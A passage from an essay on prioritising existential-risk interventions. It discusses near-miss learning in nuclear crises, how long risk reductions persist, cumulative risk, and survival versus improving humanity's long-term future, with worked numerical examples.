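A near miss might frighten people into making their world safer. The saved world would then have a better future than its dangerous past suggests, and the usual correlation would weaken and could even reverse. This can happen only if people notice how close they came, so a programme that stops an attack before anyone has heard of it would not have this effect.

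Most of the evidence comes from nuclear crises. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In NTI's *The 60th Anniversary of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the former intelligence official Rolf Mowatt-Larssen writes that the near miss shook both sides into restraining their arms race. They set up a hotline between their capitals, agreed in 1963 to limit nuclear tests, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969. The crisis probably contributed to these agreements, but the sequence alone doesn't show how much. Nine of the thirteen incidents that Lewis and colleagues list happened after 1962.

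Cohen's *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) explains how such learning might work. In laboratory studies, frightened people take fewer risks afterwards if they believe they have some control over the danger. Cohen argues that the leaders of new nuclear powers become cautious in the same way after fearing an imminent nuclear war.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not try to return the missiles to Cuba, and he stopped challenging the West over Berlin. Mao Zedong feared a Soviet nuclear attack after Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on a disputed island in 1969. China and the Soviet Union later agreed on ways to prevent further clashes, and Cohen reports that China had not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, hardly slept during a confrontation with India in May 2002, and afterwards turned from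 nuclear threats to secret diplomacy.

Three leaders are a small sample, and Cohen concedes that American pressure makes the Pakistani case hard to interpret. The theory also gives little reason to expect the lesson to last. Cohen thinks leaders learn caution from their own fear, not from reading history, so each new nuclear power would need its own near-disaster to learn it. Successors may have shared the fear, but everyone who felt it eventually dies. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, notes that the last elite witness of the Cuban crisis has died, and warns against overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons.

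Lewis and colleagues write that after the confrontation that frightened Musharraf, India developed plans for a rapid conventional invasion, known as Cold Start, and Pakistan responded by fielding a short-range nuclear missile. A retired Indian general denies that any such doctrine exists. Lewis and colleagues fear that a sudden Indian advance could now trigger a nuclear war by mistake. Cohen may be right that Pakistan's leaders became more cautious, but the two countries' weapons and plans left less room for error.

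Organisations can also fail to learn from repeated warnings. In August 2007, the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles for 36 hours. Crews had loaded them onto a bomber by mistake and flown them from North Dakota to Louisiana without doing several required checks. The air force had already identified similar carelessness at least four times.

Whether people draw the wrong lesson from a near miss depends partly on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin on how people respond to hazards such as hurricanes. People who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions. In a later article, Tinsley concludes that organisations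 can learn from near misses but often do not.

Airlines do better than most, but a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen found that they learned from a near miss only when it was of a kind already known to cause accidents (covered in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). This limit matters here because humanity has never had an accident of the kind that causes extinction. Chatham House similarly warns that overconfidence is especially dangerous in nuclear decisions, because the people who make them have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

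The reforms would also have to be very effective to offset the correlation. In the violent world of the earlier example, a near miss that permanently halved the risk from 10% to 5% per century would raise the saved world's future from 10 centuries to 20. Reaching 5,000 centuries would require cutting the risk by a factor of about 500. A single near miss is unlikely to achieve that, but it could matter much more if it led to institutions that kept reducing the risk for centuries.

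### Four catastrophes compared

The directions below are judgements about whether worlds at greater risk from each catastrophe tend to have smaller futures if they avoid it. The confidence applies to the direction of the effect, not its size.

| Catastrophe | Likely correlation | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Close to zero | Impacts don't depend on how people behave, though neglected defences may be a slight sign of a badly run world | High |
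| Engineered pandemic | Negative | Other people can use the same methods, unless the rescue also provides a general defence | Moderate |
| Nuclear war | Negative, and weaker for accidents | Hostility and careless organisations may last, though frightened leaders sometimes become more cautious | Low to moderate |
| AI takeover | Unclear, perhaps negative | Careless developers remain after a rescue, but powerful AI could also make the future larger and safer | Low |

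## What does the correlation imply for choosing between interventions?

An intervention that lowers risk for one century mostly saves dangerous worlds, but one that keeps lowering it for thousands of centuries mostly helps safe worlds, because only they last long enough to benefit from the later reductions.

Suppose the risk is constant and someone removes a fraction f of it in every century from now on. A world that could expect v/r can then expect v/((1 − f)r), so the gain is

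(f/(1 − f)) × v/r

Thorstad uses this formula in *High risk, low reward* to show that even a permanent reduction may be worth little if risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently lowering it to 18% adds five-ninths of a century's value, while lowering it to 2% adds 45 centuries' worth.

The result is very different if we don't know the risk. Suppose again that the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02% per century. A permanent 10% cut in the risk gains about 0.56v in the dangerous world and 556v in the safe one, for an average of 278v, and 99.9% of that average comes from the safe world. The same cut for one century gains 0.1v in either world, so the safe world provides half of the average gain.

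The permanent cut makes every world's expected future a ninth longer, so the prior mean is the right average to use, and the cut is worth a ninth of 2,502.5v, or about 278v. Putting the average risk of 10.01% into the formula worked for a one-century cut, but here it would give only 1.1v.

But the effect has to last an extremely long time. If a cut lasts N centuries, we multiply the formula above by 1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)ᴺ, which gives the following values for a 10% cut.

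| How long the cut lasts | Gain at 20% risk | Gain at 0.02% risk | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.10v | 0.10v | 0.10v |
| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 1.0v | 0.74v |
| 100 centuries | 0.56v | 9.9v | 5.2v |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.56v | 92v | 46v |
| Forever | 0.56v | 556v | 278v |

A 10% cut in risk gains at most 0.1v for each century it lasts. Thorstad accepts that we might found institutions that reduce risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would still be doing so in millions of years.

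### How long do effects last?

Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long an intervention reduces risk. A law that the next government repeals might have a persistence of five years, while an asteroid shield in space might work for thousands. The next table covers an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. It converts his results into time at the world's present value, assuming that value doesn't grow.

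| Persistence | Value under constant risk | Value under a time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 16 hours |
| 5 years | 4 hours | 3 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

In a time of perils, extending an intervention's effect from five years to 50 multiplies its value by ten, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles it. This is because the perils in this example last only a hundred years, and little risk remains to be reduced after they end.

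Muñoz Morán guesses that effects rarely last more than 50 years. Political and technological changes weaken them, and somebody else might have done something similar a few years later. If an action works for ten years but another person would have taken it after four, it makes a difference for only four. He offers no data for this figure, and a few treaties and institutions have lasted longer. But an effect would have to last 200 times as long to reach even the table's 100 centuries, so his guess could be far too low and the larger gains would still be unrealistic.

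### Cumulative risk

Thorstad traces the mistake in Bostrom's calculation to a confusion between the risk in one period and cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over the whole future. If the per-century risk is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Achieving Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk would require every generation for a billion years to keep the per-century risk below about two in a million.

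Thorstad therefore describes existential risk as a coordination problem between generations. If our generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million per century. Each generation has a reason to leave reducing risk to others, since it bears only a small part of the loss from extinction, and we can't monitor or punish people who live after us.

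Whether a programme reduces risk permanently or only for this century can change which programme looks best. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved at their highest estimate of a 2% chance of biological catastrophe per century. If the total risk from all sources is 20% in every century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 if the programme reduces biological risk forever, and to $250 if it does so only this century. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved, so on these figures biosecurity is the better choice only if its effect lasts.

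### Making the danger pass

The effects of most interventions probably won't last for thousands of centuries, so their long-term value has to come from temporarily vulnerable worlds, which become safe for some other reason. In those worlds, averting a catastrophe this century can save 10,000 centuries instead of five.

If there is a 1% chance that all risk disappears after this century, so that humanity lasts the full million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, the one-century biosecurity programme costs about $12 per year of life instead of $250. This assumes the programme works equally well whether or not the risk later disappears.

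Which worlds an intervention makes safer can matter far more than how much risk it removes. Suppose, as the first forecaster did, that 60% of worlds are permanently vulnerable and 10% are temporarily vulnerable. One programme removes 2 percentage points of risk from the permanently vulnerable worlds and gains 0.06v. Another removes only 0.01 percentage points from the temporarily vulnerable worlds but gains 0.1v. The second programme is better even though the first lowers overall risk 1,200 times as much.

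A reader of *Which World Gets Saved* compared this reasoning to mission hedging, in which a charity invests so that it has the most money when money does the most good. Trammell agreed that efforts to reduce risk should be most effective in the worlds where they are most valuable. In practice, that means favouring work on dangers that are unlikely to come back.

An intervention might also make a permanent vulnerability temporary. A defence against every new pathogen might do this, or a durable agreement that ends an arms race. The next table compares cutting this century's risk by a tenth with a 1% chance of making a permanently vulnerable world safe after this century. It does so for the two forecasters who disagreed about how many worlds are temporarily vulnerable.

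| | 10% temporarily vulnerable | 0.1% temporarily vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tenth of this century's risk | 20v | 0.3v |
| A 1% chance of making the danger pass | 48v | 56v |

The forecasters disagree about the value of prevention but nearly agree about the value of making the danger pass. The first should prefer to work on making the danger pass if the chance of success is better than about one in 240, and the second if it is better than about one in 19,000. So the stronger the link between present danger and a short future, the more reason we have to work on ending the danger rather than on surviving it for another century.

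This depends heavily on the new safety lasting. If the risk returns to 20% after ten centuries, the gains in the bottom row fall to about 0.05v and 0.06v. Anyone who doubts that institutions can last should also doubt that they can make a dangerous world permanently safe. But technical defences might last without any particular institution, and even a small chance of permanent safety is enough to keep the expected gains large.

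Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.1v in a permanently vulnerable world, but 200v if somebody else makes the danger pass. Gloor likewise suggested that AI safety research becomes more valuable alongside efforts to put careful developers in the lead.

### Survival or flourishing?

We could try to improve the futures in which humanity survives, rather than make survival more likely. Ord compares such efforts in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* by plotting humanity's value at each moment as a curve, so the total value of the future is the area under it. Preventing extinction extends the curve, while improving later centuries raises it.

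In MacAskill and Trammell's example, the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is 10% of the best feasible value. Raising flourishing by one percentage point gains 0.8 × 1% = 0.8% of the best feasible future. Raising survival by one point gains 1% × 10% = 0.1%, so a point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as a point of survival.

This comparison uses the prior mean. With the saved-world mean of 1.9% that the paper later calculates, raising survival by one percentage point gains only 0.019%, and raising flourishing by one point is worth about 42 times as much. The ratio stays at eight if an intervention removes the same number of percentage points of risk in both the well-run and the badly run state, as deflecting an asteroid might. It is about four if the intervention works only in the well-run state, and 80 if it works only in the badly run one.

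Work on flourishing may also succeed more in some worlds than in others, but this matters much less. The figure of 42 rises to 52 if all the improvement happens in the well-run state and falls to 33 if it all happens in the badly run state. The range is narrow because the two states' chances of surviving to enjoy the improvement, 98% and 62%, are much closer than the values of their futures, which differ by a factor of 19.

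Comparing percentage points may be unfair, because flourishing has much more room to rise than survival. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare removing 1% of each shortfall. That makes flourishing 36 times as important as survival, or about 190 times with the same correction for saved worlds. They think the true ratio before that correction is probably around 100, though their range is 1.9 to 9,801.

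They also guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable (harder to make progress on). One country can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers alone, but sharing out the resources of space fairly would need international agreement. People may also oppose changes that would leave them worse off. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that the two factors roughly cancel, but say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. With their example's ratio of 36, work on survival would be the better choice if flourishing's lower tractability outweighed its greater neglectedness by more than 36 to one. With the correction for saved worlds, that threshold rises to about 190 to one.

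*High risk, low reward* points out that a short future would also reduce the value of improving it. If the risk is known to be 20% per century, making this century and every later one 1% better gains only 0.04v, less than the 0.1v from removing a tenth of this century's risk. But if the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02%, the same improvement gains 25v, because it also benefits the safe worlds, where there is rarely a catastrophe to avert. The correlation therefore counts against preventing catastrophe much more than against improving the future.

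However, with the same uncertainty about risk, a 1% improvement would have to last about 1,600 years to be worth as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk.

### Should we only minimise existential risk?

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule with an example in which terrorists with advanced weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but its authoritarianism would make the future 5% less valuable forever. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though it would do more harm than good.

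If the saved worlds had as much value ahead of them as the others, the government would be worthwhile once the risk exceeded 5%, but if they had only a fifth as much, the risk would have to exceed about 21%. The correlation thus makes it harder to justify permanent sacrifices for survival, unless the sacrifices also make later centuries safer.

The Forethought paper divides the value of an action into two parts:

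(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x means someone takes the action, and b means they waste the time or money instead. The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact.

The second part, trajectory impact, can be negative even if the action only prevents catastrophes. Removing 5% of the risk in both the well-run and the badly run state has an existential impact of about 0.12% of the best feasible future. But its trajectory impact is about −0.10%, because it increases the number of badly run worlds that survive, so the total gain is only 0.019%.

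Maxipok would be a good guide if, whatever we did, the future would be either close to worthless or close to one very high value. The Forethought paper calls this view Dichotomy and rejects it, partly because different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them with very different results. Even if Dichotomy is true, the probability we should maximise is the chance of ever reaching a very good future, which depends on cumulative risk. A rescue that only delays extinction by a few centuries would hardly change that chance.

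### Why some people still prioritise preventing extinction

Extinction is permanent, whereas people may later undo the improvements we make to values or institutions. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen made this point in an online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He thought the case for improving the future might depend on lock-in, where the world soon enters a state it is very unlikely to leave.

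MacAskill replied that lock-in this century, through AI-enforced institutions or the settlement of distant stars, is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. MacAskill put the chance that events this century doom all intelligent life from Earth, including any successors to humanity, at perhaps 1% to 5%.

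Mogensen also said that survival would be stable if humanity got through a time of perils. This condition matters because the effect of a rescue can fade too. If the risk stays at 20% per century, about two-thirds of rescued worlds perish within the next five centuries. A change in values that lasted a thousand years would outlast most of them. The permanence of extinction is therefore a strong reason to favour prevention only when the rescued world would go on to last a long time.

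Other supporters of prevention argue that it is more tractable. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that the long-term future is complex, that we have little evidence about how to influence it, and that reliable interventions are hard to identify. We know more about the likely sources of extinction. This is probably the best objection to the ratio of 42, which compares a percentage point of each kind without considering how hard it is to achieve.

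Prevention also appeals to people with different moral views. In a *Discussion Thread* from the same debate, one participant felt uncomfortable about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, since many visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago look bad today. Another disagreed with prioritising prevention, because humanity will die out eventually and preventing extinction "just kicks the can down the road". They didn't mind whether the end came in 500 years or 600. The correlation makes this attitude more relevant, since preventing a catastrophe may often add only a few centuries.

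People who survive can also try to improve the future later. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill agreed that we can leave such work for later if other people will then do it, but said that this argument is generally overstated. The argument is weakest for badly run worlds, where people may not take up the work.

### The people alive now

The death of everyone alive today would be a terrible loss even if humanity had no long future. About eight billion people are alive now in every world type, so their number is uncorrelated with the risk an intervention removes. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, whether the world is safe or dangerous.

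High risk therefore strengthens this part of the case. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk saves 160 million present lives in expectation, compared with 160,000 for a tenth of a 0.02% risk. In the Simple Model, the two reductions have the same total value, but more of that value comes soon when the risk is high. This century accounts for a fifth of the value of a rescue if the risk stays at 20%, and one part in 5,000 if it stays at 0.02%.

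Governments might be willing to pay a lot to protect their own citizens. The United States values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. MacAskill and Trammell infer that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. In the symposium, one participant objected that the government spends far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, so the figure doesn't reflect a consistent public attitude. Tremlett added that officials designed the figure for much smaller choices. These objections are good reasons to doubt that anyone will spend the trillion dollars, but they don't show that the lives are worth less.

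Thorstad accepts in *High risk, low reward* that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. The biosecurity programme would meet the American standard if the risk is as high as 2% per century. Removing a hundredth of that risk would save 1.6 million present lives in expectation for $250 billion, or about $156,000 each. But the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who counted only present lives should prefer them. At the lowest risk estimate Thorstad cites, 1.6 in a million per century, the programme would save only 128 present lives in expectation, at about $2 billion each.
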